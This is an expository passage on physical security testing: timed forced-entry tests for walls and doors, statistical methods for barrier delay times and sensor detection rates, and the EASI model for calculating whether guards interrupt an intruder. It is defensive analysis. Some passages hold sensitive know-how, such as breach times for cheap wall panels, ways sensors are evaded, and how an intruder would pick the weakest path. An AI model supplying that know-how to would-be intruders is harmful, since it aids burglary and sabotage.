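Insurers could test the convention against claims records if the records showed, for each grade, how many insured safes burglars attacked, how many they opened, how much they took, and whether there was an alarm. Wertheim doesn't cite any such records for its figures. The comparison would also have to allow for differences between owners. People who install a certified alarm may also have better doors or live closer to a police station, so fewer claims from them wouldn't show that the alarm alone had halved the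 risk.

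## Timed forced-entry tests for doors, walls and windows

Burglars usually have to get into a building before they can attack a safe, so laboratories also time attacks on doors, windows and sections of wall. A hole in a wall has to let a person through, so testers must make a much larger opening than they need to defeat a safe. Standards also differ in the number of attackers, the tools allowed and how time is counted.

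### Five-minute walls for embassies

The US State Department tests building parts for embassies under its standard SD-STD-01.01, which simulates a mob trying to force its way in. The standard has levels of 5, 15 and 60 minutes. According to the New Zealand facade company Thermosash (2022), two people attack at the 5-minute level and six at the higher levels, with more tools at each successive level.

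Tru Compliance's *Physical Security Protection 101*, a commercial guide, traces the department's physical security requirements to the 1983 attacks on the US embassy and the Marine barracks in Beirut. Both attacks were bombings, so they poorly explain a test that uses sledgehammers. The test's mob scenario more closely resembles the 1979 storming of the US embassy in Tehran, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that Tehran prompted the standard.

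The U.S. Department of State calls the test protocol proprietary in *DS Approval of the National Institute for Aviation Research* (2015), a letter accrediting a Kansas laboratory. But the U.S. Army has published a detailed account of one set of tests. *Forced Entry Testing of Five-Minute Walls* (Malone and Watt, 1996) describes 13 attacks on six wall panels, each eight feet square, over two days in 1995. The State Department had designed the panels to hold for five minutes and to use materials it could buy cheaply at foreign posts.

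The regular attackers were two muscular 19-year-old construction workers with no experience of forced-entry testing. Their tools included two 10-pound sledgehammers, a 120-pound battering ram, a four-foot crowbar, wedges and chisels. A wall counted as breached once they had pushed a rigid object completely through the hole, either a box measuring 12 by 12 by 8 inches or a cylinder 12 inches long and 12 inches across. The clock kept running while they changed tools or swapped places. If the wall had not been breached after five minutes, officials could let the men rest and then continue, so that the test gave an actual breach time and not only a pass.

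| Wall panel | Times to get through (min:sec) |
|---|---|
| Wood studs with boards | 2:45, 3:11, 3:35, 4:56 |
| Wood studs with plywood | 2:50, 4:50, 5:12, 5:49, and one attack that failed in 5:00 |
| Concrete block, two layers of plywood on the attacked side | 14:31 |
| Concrete block, one layer of plywood on the attacked side | 4:48 |
| Concrete block, two layers of boards on the attacked side | One attack, which failed in 5:00 |
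| Concrete block, one layer of boards on the attacked side | 3:01 |

The times for the first panel ranged from 2:45 to 4:56, depending on where and how the men attacked. The slowest attack was the first of the whole series, when the men alternated single swings. From the second attack on, each man took at least five swings before swapping, which Malone and Watt found much more efficient. An analyst who had only the first result would have overstated the wall's delay by more than two minutes.

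In another attack, the men lost both sledgehammers through the hole they had made, and the rules did not allow them to retrieve the tools. The wall survived the five minutes, but the men got through 12 seconds after the attack resumed. Malone and Watt considered the result inconclusive because the men were standing on a raised platform. At ground level they could have recovered the hammers and would probably have got in within the five minutes.

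The strongest panel held for 14:31 on the test clock, but the men took two long rests, so nearly an hour passed between the first blow and the box going through. A panel of the same design with one less layer of plywood lasted 4:48. The plywood cushioned the blows and kept the broken block in place, but it may not explain the whole difference, because the men attacked the two panels at different spots.

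### ASTM F3038 and the parts of a threat

ASTM International, an American standards body, publishes a similar test for commercial, government and military buildings. Its *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021), known as F3038, defines the threat by the tools, the number of attackers and the sophistication of the attack. The test fixes all three by simulating a spontaneous mob of six people with hand tools from a set list. The levels are 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes, and a customer can ask for another time.

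The test director receives full plans of the product and picks its weakest spots. The attackers are not allowed to inspect the product beforehand, so they get their inside knowledge as instructions. They attack each different part, such as a lock or a pane of glass, for the full rated time, and the weakest part determines the rating. A 15-minute door with four different parts therefore undergoes an hour of attack in total.

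In tests longer than 15 minutes, the team may rest for five minutes after every 15 minutes of work. The rests don't count, so a 60-minute test can last 75 minutes. BNP Media's *Design to Protect*, a manufacturer-sponsored course, says a 60-minute test can involve more than 2,400 sledgehammer blows, about 40 a minute. If a tool breaks, the team has to manage without it, which favors the product because a real mob might bring a spare. UL's safe testers, by contrast, can stop the clock to replace a drill bit.

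### The European classes

The European standard EN 1627 sorts doors, windows and shutters into six resistance classes, RC1 to RC6. The edition from DIN, the German standards body, includes steady-load tests, impact tests for the lowest three classes, and attacks by a person with tools.

The assumed burglar becomes better equipped with each class. *Testing services for burglary resistance*, a guide from the Swiss university BFH, describes an opportunist who kicks or shoulders the door and avoids noise, then a burglar who also uses screwdrivers, pliers and wedges. At RC3 the tester also has a 70-centimetre crowbar, according to the manufacturer Arbonia's page *Burglar resistance*. At the higher classes testers may use power tools, including angle grinders with discs of up to 125 millimetres at RC5 and 250 millimetres at RC6.

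EN 1627 distinguishes resistance time, which is net working time, from test time, which is the maximum for the whole attempt, including rests, tool changes and looking for weak points (Thermosash, 2022). The limits are 10 minutes of work in a 30-minute test at RC4, 15 in 40 at RC5, and 20 in 50 at RC6. The lowest class, the German RC 1 N, requires no resistance time, according to baukobox's German building guide *Basic knowledge*.

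### What 15 minutes means

The table compares 15-minute ratings for building parts with the TL-15 rating for safes.

| Rating | Attackers | Tools | Opening that counts as entry | What the 15 minutes include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-STD-01.01, 15-minute level | Six | Hand tools, more than at the 5-minute level | Passes a 12 × 12 × 8 in. box or a 12 × 12 in. cylinder | The whole attack, including tool changes, if timed like the 1995 tests |
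| ASTM F3038, 15-minute level | Six | Listed hand tools | Passes an oval block of 400 × 225 × 300 mm (about 16 × 9 × 12 in.) | The whole attack, apart from safety stops |
| EN 1627, RC5 | One tester | Drills, reciprocating saws, small angle grinders | Fits one of the standard's templates | Tool work only, within a 40-minute test |
| UL 687, TL-15 safe | Two | Hand tools, portable electric tools, pressure devices | Six square inches | Tool work only |

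The two American standards use different test shapes. A hole must be at least 96 square inches to let the State Department's box through, and about 110 for ASTM's oval block. At the 5-minute level, the State Department uses two attackers and ASTM uses six.

Delay times rated under different schemes can't be added. Suppose intruders face an F3038 door rated at 15 minutes and then an RC5 door. Six people with sledgehammers should need at least 15 minutes for the first door, but the RC5 test doesn't cover an attack by six people, so the second door might delay them for much less time. A burglar with an angle grinder should need at least 15 minutes for the RC5 door, but the F3038 test doesn't cover grinders. In both cases the ratings support a total of 15 minutes, not 30, because the two doors were tested against different attacks.

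Substituting one rating for another causes the same problem. A buyer who accepts an F3038 door in place of an RC5 door gets protection against a mob but no evidence of how well the door resists power tools. Some manufacturers list several ratings for one product. Manton Doors' *Embassy Series* door, for example, has 5-minute ratings under both American standards and an RC3 rating.

### Why a grid says more than one scale

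The British standard *LPS 1175* (2024), from the testing group BRE, gives each rating a letter from A to H for the tool kit and number of attackers, and a number for the minimum delay, which can be 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes. City Security Magazine's *An effective response to risk diversity* counts 48 possible combinations. A15 and H15 both mean a minimum delay of 15 minutes, but H15 is against a much better-equipped team.

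Issue 8 of the standard introduced the grid in January 2019. Earlier issues had a single scale from 1 to 8 that tied each tool kit to one time. Security Magazine's *The Thinking Behind Recent Changes in LPS 1175* gives the example of a buyer who wanted five minutes of resistance and had to specify security rating 3, even if resistance to tool kit C was unnecessary. According to the trade publication IFSEC Global, buyers who feared sledgehammer raids had to specify at least ten minutes under the old scale, although raiders might stay for only one, three or five.

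Suppose a laboratory tests two shutters against two kits:

| | Holds against kit C | Holds against kit D | Old rating | Current ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutter P | 12 min | 2 min | 3 | C10 and D1 |
| Shutter Q | 6 min | 6 min | 3 | C5 and D5 |

The two shutters have the same rating on the old scale. If an alarm is triggered at first touch and a guard is eight minutes away, P is the right choice against burglars with kit C. If the likely attackers have kit D and the guard is four minutes away, Q is better. The buyer can choose the number based on the guard's response time and the letter based on the expected type of attacker. However, the letter still combines tools with the number of attackers, so a buyer can't specify the same tools with more attackers.

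BRE uses a similar grid in LPS 1673, which covers a lone violent intruder. BRE's *Assuring protection against forced entry* describes this intruder as using blades and blunt tools without caring about noise.

A planner can add up the delays of several layers more safely when both parts of the rating are visible. International Security Expo (2021) suggests using two F5 layers to get ten minutes of delay against an F-level threat. This is reasonable because both layers face the same attackers. An F5 layer followed by a C5 layer gives ten minutes against kit C, assuming that lighter tools are never quicker, but can be relied on for only five minutes against kit F.

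### How repeatable the times are

Britain's standards body, BSI, has publicly criticised the European tests. Its *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021) is the British edition of EN 1630, the manual attack test behind the RC classes. BSI has to publish the standard because it is a member of the European standards organisation, but its committee voted against EN 1627 and its three test methods and appealed against their ratification. The committee believes that the standards miss lock attacks known in the UK and that laboratories can't reliably reproduce the results. According to the European text, which BSI reprints, specifying how testers use each tool makes results more reproducible. BSI directs users to PAS 24:2022, a British alternative with stricter requirements for doors and windows.

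The 1995 wall tests suggest that the British committee has a point. Their results depended on technique, where the men stood and whether they lost a hammer, even though the tool list never changed. Machines can remove some of this variation. *ASTM F3561*, on the American Institute of Architects' website, describes a newer ASTM test that fires bullets at a door or window and then hits it with a 100-pound pendulum from set heights. This makes comparisons between products fairer, but human attackers are better at finding weaknesses because they can see a hinge working loose and change their aim.

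### Frames, neighboring walls and several teams

A rating covers a product as the laboratory mounted it. ASTM requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's installation instructions in a frame that simulates steel or concrete, and it counts a failure of the recommended mounting hardware as a failure of the product. EN 1630 doesn't evaluate the product's attachment to the building. Under either standard, a builder who uses shorter bolts or hangs a door in soft brick can weaken the door without changing its label.

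EN 1630 also excludes walls and roofs, although Germany's edition of EN 1627 adds requirements for the surrounding wall. In the Army's tests, two men with sledgehammers broke through the middle of a wood-stud panel in 2 minutes 50 seconds, so a door that resists attack for 15 minutes would add almost no delay in such a wall. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Design to Resist Forced Entry* (2020) assumes that attackers will always find the weakest element, and requires the walls, floor, roof and openings of a defence layer to provide the same delay.

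These ratings also don't cover simultaneous attacks on several elements. The Department of Defense considers six the largest number of people who can work effectively on one opening, so a crowd of 18 could attack three doors at once. If each door has a 20 percent chance of giving way within its rated time and the doors fail independently, the chance that at least one gives way is about 49 percent (1 − 0.8³). Doors of the same model may share a weakness, which would make them more likely to fail together and lower the figure, but not below the 20 percent for a single door.

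## How barrier delay times and sensor detection rates are measured

Laboratory ratings cover safes, doors and wall panels, but an intruder may also have to climb fences, cross open ground, carry tools and undo bolts on the way to the target. Analysing the whole path requires a time for each of these tasks and the probability that someone notices the intruder during it. In the United States, much of this data comes from government tests in the 1970s.

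### Where delay times come from

Moore published early results for the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, in *Barrier Penetration Tests* (1974). That year he also reported on six days of tests for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency in *DNA/NBS/Crane NAD Barrier Tests*.

Sandia tested perimeter barriers against prepared attackers, who broke through or bridged over them with equipment ranging from simple to complex and also tried to get through with a light vehicle. Most of the barriers delayed attackers somewhat longer than a standard security fence, but the tests confirmed that it is hard to delay intruders for long, even with barbed tape. A vehicle barrier helped because attackers then had to carry their equipment on foot.

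Analysts get such times from handbooks or software. The military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* gives penetration times for barriers such as walls, roofs and doors. These are net working times, so the handbook calls them "inherently conservative". Sandia's path-analysis software has a library of ways to defeat each type of barrier, and once the analyst specifies the barrier, it supplies a time and a detection probability for each.

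Outsiders can check few of these numbers. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) uses real Sandia test data but withholds what the testers attacked, for security reasons. A public list of the quickest way through each barrier would help intruders, but without these details readers can't tell whether a published delay time applies to a given door. Even insiders know little about how their predecessors collected the data. Sandia's test teams had no standard protocol, so it is hard to repeat an old test or work out how skilled the attackers were.

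### Problems with using the fastest time

Budgets and schedules often limit a delay test to six repetitions or fewer, and many tasks get only one, two or three. Analysts traditionally reduced these results to a single time per task, often close to the fastest, and added these up. Where they had no full-scale test, they used expert opinion or a smaller-scale test. They also multiplied some times by a factor for conditions such as smoke or gunfire, and often chose the factor themselves.

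Assuming a fast time for one task is cautious, but adding many fast times together makes the total much more cautious. Suppose an attack has six tasks, and for each one the analyst uses a time that only one team in ten would match. If the six times are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, only about one team in 1,200 would match the total. Rivera and colleagues point out that the total therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. Breaching a wall with explosives can count as one task or as six, including setting the charge, retreating and clearing debris. Six cautious times can add up to much less than one cautious time for the whole breach.

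Repeated tests also bias the measured delay times, because testers get better at attacking the same barrier, as the two construction workers did in the Army's 1995 wall tests. A real intruder usually has one chance. An intruder may be able to practise on a copy, but how closely it matches the real barrier depends on how much the intruder knows about the site.

These practices make barriers look weaker than they are against most attackers. Rivera and colleagues object mainly to the cost, because a site that plans for an unrealistically fast attack may pay for guards and barriers it doesn't need. They also warn that long, complicated attacks get the most unrealistic timelines, because analysts add up more cautious estimates for them, so an analyst comparing paths could spend money on the wrong one.

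### Replacing single times with distributions

Rivera and colleagues instead give each task a probability distribution, which describes how likely each possible time is. They use Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior (what analysts believe before a test) and updates it with the test results. In one of their illustrations, analysts expect a task to take 30 units of time, but ten new tests average 15, so the updated estimate is 16.1. With only one test result of 15, the estimate would be 24.1, because a single result is weaker evidence.

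For each path, the analyst lists the tasks, collects old data and expert judgments, and calculates a distribution of times for each task. In the main example, Rivera and colleagues assume task times follow a lognormal distribution, which rules out negative times and allows for a few very slow attempts. They centre the prior for each task on its test average but make it very wide so it has little influence on the result. A computer then repeatedly draws a random time for each task and adds the times up, which gives a distribution of the total time for the path.

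The example has seven barriers and 28 tasks. The testers performed some tasks 12 times, others only once, and most three to five times. For the first barrier, they timed the first task at 75, 64 and 61 seconds and the second at 113, 106 and 100 seconds.

| Method | Total delay |
|---|---|
| Half the average time for every task | 27 min |
| Average time for every task | 54 min |
| One and a half times the average for every task | 81 min |
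| Distribution: 2.5 percent of attacks are faster than this | 38 min |
| Distribution: half of attacks are faster than this | 58 min |
| Distribution: 97.5 percent of attacks are faster than this | 239 min |

The first row follows the traditional practice of halving the average to allow for very capable attackers. Under the distribution, fewer than one attack in 40 would take less than 38 minutes, so 27 minutes looks far too pessimistic. If a sensor detects the intruders at the first barrier and guards always arrive 35 minutes later, an analyst who halves the averages would conclude that the guards arrive eight minutes late. Under the distribution, they have a better than 97 percent chance of arriving in time.

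However, the distribution treats the tasks as independent, so a team that is quick at one task is no more likely to be quick at the next. Real teams probably differ in skill, so an expert team may be fast at nearly everything. In the extreme case, where a team's speed relative to other teams is the same on every task, the 2.5 percent figure would be the sum of the 2.5 percent times for the 28 tasks, which is about 17 minutes instead of 38. The true figure probably lies between 17 and 38 minutes, as does the 27 minutes that looked too pessimistic. The example therefore doesn't show that the old practice is wrong for a site that expects expert attackers.

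The slow end of the distribution is even less reliable. Rivera and colleagues attribute the wide range to the small number of tests and to large differences between trials of the same task. One task averages 18 seconds, but its distribution runs from 1.4 to 216 seconds. The upper total of 239 minutes therefore mostly reflects how little data there is, and a site shouldn't count on it as delay. The third barrier accounts for about 70 percent of the average total, so a few more tests of its longest tasks would improve the estimate more than many tests of the short ones.

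The method can also account for stress, tiredness and poor light. Rivera and colleagues suggest, based on studies of operators in nuclear power plant emergencies, that doubling task times is justified in some conditions. But the rule they cite doubles the rate of human error under severe time pressure, and an attacker who makes twice as many mistakes doesn't necessarily take twice as long. They consider it best to use separate distributions for experts, trained attackers and ordinary people, but found too little data to do so. They acknowledge that their results depend on the quality of the underlying tests.

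### Attacks that fail on their own

Some attacks fail before guards arrive, for example because a power tool won't start or the attackers strip the thread of a bolt. Rivera and colleagues included a way to calculate the chance of such failures. Sandia National Laboratories' *Risk Informed Timeline Development* (2022), a slide presentation, uses this in a new approach to timelines. For each task, experts estimate the shortest, average and longest time, and the probability that the attackers succeed. Analysts arrange the tasks in an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a task can succeed or fail, and update the estimates when they get new test results.

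Accounting for how often an attack works can change which attack looks most dangerous. Suppose guards need 40 minutes to reach a vault. One attack takes 20 minutes but depends on a delicate tool that works 40 percent of the time. Another takes 35 minutes and works 90 percent of the time. An analyst who looks for the fastest attack would worry about the first, but the second succeeds more than twice as often. Cutting the guards' response time to 30 minutes would stop the second attack but not the first.

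Sandia tried the approach on an example scenario with two individual experts and one group of experts, and tested several of the tasks they were least sure about. The experts' estimates varied so much that Sandia had low confidence in the numerical results. It proposed collecting more test data and having the experts discuss their reasoning with each other. Discussion might correct misunderstandings, but it could also make the experts agree without making them more accurate, so more test data seem more useful.

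Sandia also wants a tool that lists the source of each task time in a timeline and marks those based on expert judgment. This would let a site's managers see how much of a result comes from measurement.

### How many test crossings are enough

Testers measure a sensor's detection rate by walking, running or crawling through the area it covers, at a set speed and along marked lines, and recording whether it raises an alarm. *Security Technology Testing and Evaluation Manual* (Aragon, Baum and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure for Sandia. High-security sites might require a sensor to detect at least 90 percent of intruders, with 95 percent confidence. They set a confidence level because a poor sensor can do well in a short test by luck.

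If a sensor detects exactly 90 percent of crossings, the chance that it detects 29 in a row is 0.9 to the 29th power, or about 0.047. This is below 5 percent, so after 29 detections in 29 trials, a tester can claim a detection rate of at least 90 percent with 95 percent confidence. With 28 trials the chance is 0.052, which is slightly too high. Aragon and colleagues ask for 30 detections in 30 trials, which supports a claim of at least 90.5 percent at the same confidence.

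| Trials | Misses | Detection rate supported at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 74% |
| 29 | 0 | 90% |
| 30 | 1 | 85% |
| 46 | 1 | 90% |
| 59 | 0 | 95% |
| 299 | 0 | 99% |

The 90 percent is the minimum rate the test supports, and the real rate may be higher. A sensor that detects 99 percent of crossings would pass the same 30-trial test about three times in four, but demonstrating that rate would take 299 trials without a miss. A sensor that detects 95 percent meets the requirement but would fail the 30-trial test almost four times in five.

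Testers can undermine the confidence level by repeating the test until the sensor passes. A sensor that detects exactly 90 percent has about a 4 percent chance of passing one 30-trial test, but about a 35 percent chance of passing at least one of ten. A site that relies on a test report to buy sensors therefore also needs to know about any failed tests. Adjusting the sensor between tests is legitimate if the final test doesn't count earlier trials.

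The rate also depends on which trials the testers combine. Aragon and colleagues test walking and crawling separately, but combine results from different positions. In their example of an indoor sensor that detects body heat, a small person crosses the sensor's view three times at each of 11 distances. The sensor detects all 33 crossings, which supports a rate of 91 percent. The three crossings at any one distance support a rate of only 37 percent for that distance. Their example of an outdoor microwave sensor has one trial at each position along the beam.

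Combining positions is reasonable if the sensor works equally well everywhere, but the same indoor example suggests it may not. The manufacturer advertises a range of about nine metres. When the small person walks straight towards the sensor, it reacts at an average of 6.2 metres, with a range of 4.0 to 7.6 metres depending on the angle. Aragon and colleagues recommend placing the sensor where intruders have to cross its view, and adding more sensors if one can't cover every route. The average detection rate over all positions is right for intruders who cross at random, but too high for one who knows the weakest spot.

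### False alarms, nuisance alarms and weather

A sensor that raised an alarm constantly would detect every intruder, so testers also count unwanted alarms. A nuisance alarm has a known cause other than an intruder, such as wind or an animal. A false alarm has no identifiable cause. Aragon and colleagues warn that unexplained alarms could also come from an intruder testing the system. Making a sensor more sensitive usually increases both detection and nuisance alarms, so they recommend finding the least sensitive setting that still detects the required intruders, then counting alarms at that setting.

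Typical limits for an outdoor sensor are three nuisance alarms and one false alarm a day, averaged over 30 days. For an indoor sensor, the same numbers apply to 100 days. The outdoor limits allow many unwanted alarms at a large site. With a three-kilometre perimeter and a sensor every 100 metres, a site could have 120 a day, or one every 12 minutes, and still meet them.

In Aragon and colleagues' microwave example, the sensor raises 48 nuisance alarms in 30 days, 38 of them during a snowstorm. Coyotes cause six and a badger causes two. The average is 1.6 a day, above the example's limit of one but below the typical limit of three. Without the snow alarms, it would be 0.3 a day. The average also doesn't reflect that most of the alarms come in a single storm, when operators have the most trouble seeing what caused them. After the test, the manufacturer mentions that a water-repellent coating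 would have prevented most of the snow alarms. Checking this would take another 30 days, and it might not snow.

Weather can also stop a sensor from detecting people. Testers start in good conditions and repeat only some of the trials in rain, fog or wind, because hundreds of crossings in a storm are hard to arrange. The official detection rate therefore often describes performance in good weather. In *Intrusion Detection Sensors*, an overview of Sandia's tests for the Department of Energy, Williams writes that designers must consider the features of a site that affect sensors. Duke (1987) installed six perimeter systems at both a temperate and a northern site to record their responses to different weather and intrusions. A site with a different climate from the test location needs its own tests.

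### The operator who judges the alarm

P_D, the probability of detection, depends on the operator as well as the sensor, and Aragon and colleagues add a third factor, the probability that the alarm signal gets through. Tests of a single sensor leave out the operator and the signal because the alarm system doesn't exist yet, so the calculation sets both probabilities to 1. If a site later uses the sensor's 90 percent detection rate as its P_D, it assumes perfect communication and perfect operators. With 99 percent for communication and 70 percent for the operator, P_D would be about 62 percent.

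The operator's part in detection is the hardest to measure, and Aragon and colleagues leave methods for measuring it to a later edition of their manual. Sandia's outline *Performance Tests of Physical Security Technologies* gives a standard of four to six pixels per square foot for camera images, but a sharp image only helps if the operator looks at it and interprets it correctly. An operator who has seen hundreds of alarms caused by animals may expect the next one to be an animal too, and guards have dismissed genuine alarms during real burglaries. Aragon and colleagues make the strong claim that detection falls to zero once unwanted alarms reach a critical level.

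A site could measure the detection rate of the whole chain from sensor to operator by staging intrusions at random times without telling the operators, and counting how often they call for a response. Each trial takes more effort than a walk past a sensor, and operators become more alert once they know about the tests. But the statistics are the same as for sensor tests, so 29 successes in 29 staged intrusions would support a 90 percent rate.

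### Test walkers and real intruders

A test walker follows a marked line at a fixed speed, while an intruder can choose the route, speed and weather, and may know which sensor is in use. Under Sandia's test outline, planners decide whether the intruder has no, partial or full knowledge of the system. The standard walk and crawl tests cover slow and small intruders, but the test subjects aren't trying to fool the sensor.

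Aragon and colleagues recommend separate vulnerability tests, in which testers try to defeat a sensor by avoiding the area it covers or by crossing that area without setting it off. They consider avoidance much easier and cheaper to test. They also state that all sensors can be defeated and that testing can never prove a sensor has no weaknesses. Because testers could keep looking indefinitely, Aragon and colleagues suggest spending about 10 percent of the test budget on these tests at high-security sites. Information about serious weaknesses often becomes classified.

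The 90 percent rate therefore applies only to people who move like the test subjects. If testers find a method that usually defeats the sensor, the detection rate against someone who knows that method could be close to zero. Designers can reduce this risk by combining sensors that work on different principles, so that a method that defeats one is less likely to defeat the others.

### Which way the errors go

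Delay times are usually shorter than a real intruder would need. Testers are often highly capable and get better with practice, and analysts tend to use their fastest results and may count only the time spent using tools. These errors make planning more cautious, because a site that relies on the times expects intruders to arrive sooner than they probably will. But times from the 1970s reflect the tools of that decade, so a modern tool may be much faster, and a time based on an expert's guess could be wrong in either direction.

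Detection rates are more likely to be too high. Testers measure them mostly in good weather, on people who aren't trying to avoid detection, and without an operator who might dismiss the alarm. Reporting the rate at a confidence level understates how well most good sensors perform in these tests, but it only corrects for the small number of trials, not for testing the wrong kind of intruder.

Underestimating barrier delay doesn't make up for overestimating sensor detection, because delay counts only after detection. If a site's only sensor has a stated detection probability (P_D) of 90 percent but detects a careful intruder 50 percent of the time, the probability of interrupting that intruder can't exceed 50 percent, even if the barriers hold for twice as long as the analyst assumed.

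## Calculating the probability of interruption

Analysts need a model of the whole attack path to combine barrier delay times and sensor detection rates into a probability of interruption (P_I), the probability that guards would arrive in time. The best-documented model is Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), by Harold Bennett of Sandia. In *EASI*, Bennett (1977) presented it as a simple method for a programmable pocket calculator and warned that its usefulness depends on the user choosing the right attack sequences and finding data that fit them.

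*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) contains the program listings and the full derivation. *EASI Model*, an appendix to the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, still uses the same definitions.

### The formulas

EASI represents an attack as a sequence of tasks. For each task, the analyst enters the mean time, the standard deviation (how much the time varies between attempts), and the detection probability P_D of any sensor at the start of the task. The analyst also enters the mean and standard deviation of the guards' response time, and P_C, the probability that an alarm reaches them.

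A sensor raises an effective alarm only if it detects the intruder and the message gets through:

P_A = P_D × P_C

The next step is the chance that the guards arrive in time after that alarm. The intruder's remaining time is the sum of all the tasks from the sensor to the end of the path. Its variance is the sum of the squared standard deviations of those tasks. With P_R as the probability that the guards arrive before the intruder finishes:

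z = (mean remaining time − mean response time) ÷ √(variance of remaining time + variance of response time)

P_R = Φ(z)

Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. In a spreadsheet, NORM.S.DIST(z, TRUE) calculates it. If the two mean times are equal, z is 0 and the probability of interruption is 0.5. Bennett and Sasser's calculator program replaces Φ(z) with e^(1.7z) ÷ (1 + e^(1.7z)), which is always within about 0.01 of the exact value.

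Finally, EASI adds up the sensors. Each one counts only if every earlier sensor failed to raise an alarm:

P_I = P_A1 × P_R1 + (1 − P_A1) × P_A2 × P_R2 + (1 − P_A1) × (1 − P_A2) × P_A3 × P_R3 + …

### One path, worked through

Suppose an intruder has to climb a fence, cross open ground, break through an outer door and a vault door, and then spend a minute at the target. Guards take 300 seconds on average to respond, and 95 percent of alarms reach them. The standard deviation of each time is 30 percent of its mean, roughly as in Sandia's *Path Analysis* (2011), a training exercise with model answers.

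| Task | Mean time | P_D | Time left at the start | Chance guards are in time (P_R) | Chance the first alarm comes here | Contribution to P_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 10 s | 0.5 | 430 s | 0.860 | 0.475 | 0.409 |
| Open ground | 30 s | 0 | 420 s | no sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Outer door | 90 s | 0.8 | 390 s | 0.774 | 0.399 | 0.309 |
| Vault door | 240 s | 0.9 | 300 s | 0.500 | 0.108 | 0.054 |
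| Target | 60 s | 0 | 60 s | no sensor | 0 | 0 |

At the outer door, the intruder has 390 seconds of work left. The standard deviations of the last three tasks are 27, 72 and 18 seconds, which combine to √(27² + 72² + 18²) = 79 seconds. Including the guards' standard deviation of 90 seconds raises this to 120, so z = (390 − 300) ÷ 120 = 0.75 and P_R = 0.774. The outer door's sensor raises an alarm with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the fence sensor fails to raise one with probability 0.525, so the probability that the first alarm comes from the outer door is 0.76 × 0.525 = 0.399.

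The contributions add up to a P_I of 0.77, and the calculator's approximation gives 0.78. An alarm reaches the guards in 98 percent of attacks, so in most failures the guards know about the attack but arrive too late.

| Change to the path | P_I |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Vault door takes 480 s instead of 240 s | 0.95 |
| Guards need 900 s instead of 300 s | 0.04 |
| Only sensor is at the last task, and it never misses | 0.004 |
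| Fence sensor improved from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.84 |
| Vault door sensor never misses | 0.78 |

A perfect sensor on the vault door hardly helps because few intruders get that far without raising an alarm, and the guards have only an even chance of catching them there. Doubling the door's delay helps much more because it also gives the guards more time after alarms at the fence and outer door. The approximation is less reliable for small probabilities. When the only sensor is at the last task, it gives 0.011, more than twice the exact figure.

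Bennett and Sasser's example involves a saboteur, a camera with a P_D of 0.3 and two doors whose sensors each have a P_D of 0.97. The guards need four minutes to respond, and P_I is 0.35. The camera contributes 0.27 of this. The sensor on the outer door contributes 0.08, since the saboteur has only 3.6 minutes of work left when it triggers, and the one on the inner door contributes almost nothing. Increasing the camera's P_D to 0.8 raises P_I to 0.75. Halving the response time instead, with the original camera, raises P_I to 0.91.

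### When the alarm sounds during a task

EASI puts every sensor at the start of a task. If a sensor reacts only when a door opens, Bennett and Sasser tell the user to enter it at the start of the next task. If both doors in the worked path have switches that react when the door opens, instead of sensors that react to the first blow, P_I falls from 0.77 to 0.61, although each sensor's probability of detection is unchanged.

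A set of Sandia training slides gives a similar example. A saboteur uses power tools to cut through a wall in 110 seconds, and the sensor reacts with 50 seconds of cutting left. The guards need 120 seconds to respond, but the saboteur needs only 105 more to finish the attack, so the alarm comes too late and P_I for the path is 0.71. If the sensor reacted as cutting began, the alarm would come in time and P_I would be 0.91.

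### Finding the weakest path

Analysts map an intruder's possible paths in an adversary sequence diagram, which represents a site as a series of areas from the outside to the target, separated by protection layers. Each layer consists of the elements an intruder could go through, such as a gate, a fence, a door or a wall, and each element has its own detection probability and delay. A path goes through one element in each layer.

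Sandia's *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, written for the International Training Course in 2007, describes a sample facility whose six layers have 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 elements, which makes 72 ways in. A thief also has to get out and can take a different route, so there are 72², or 5,184, paths for theft. If one wall of the innermost enclosure also borders the building's corridor, an intruder can skip a room. The course draws this as a "jump" between areas that aren't adjacent in the diagram, and the jump adds 18 more ways in.

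The diagram leaves out some of the geography. One gate may be much closer to a building's door than another, but the course advises using an average or minimum distance for the whole area. The minimum is safer because the average can be longer than the route between a particular gate and door.

The weakest path is often not the fastest. Suppose the building in the worked example has a section of wall that takes 180 seconds to get through, twice as long as the outer door, but whose sensor has a P_D of only 0.2. P_I is 0.73 through the wall and 0.77 through the door. An analyst who looked only for the fastest path would miss the wall, which determines the site's P_I of 0.73.

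### The critical detection point as a shortcut

Analysts who treat all times as fixed can calculate P_I by hand, as the chance of detection at or before the critical detection point. To find that point, they start at the end of the path and add task times backwards until the total exceeds the response time. A training module from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States applies this method to a theft with a response time of 100 seconds, starting with the 10 seconds the thief needs to climb out over the fence.

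The critical detection point also suggests how to search for the weakest path. Before it, an intruder does best by choosing elements with a low detection probability, even if they are slow. After it, detection no longer matters, so the intruder should choose the elements with the shortest delay.

Sandia's slides apply this to a simple site with a response time of 70 seconds. An intruder needs 30 seconds to get through the area in front of the target and 50 seconds at the target itself, so an alarm at the building's outer layer leaves 80 seconds, which is enough time to respond. The lowest detection probabilities are 0.35 at the fence and 0.75 at a duct into the building, so P_I is 1 − 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.84. For the building layer, the slides combine the duct's detection probability with a door's shorter delay, although no single route has both. This can make a site look weaker than it is, but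 here the route over the fence and through the duct also gives 0.84.

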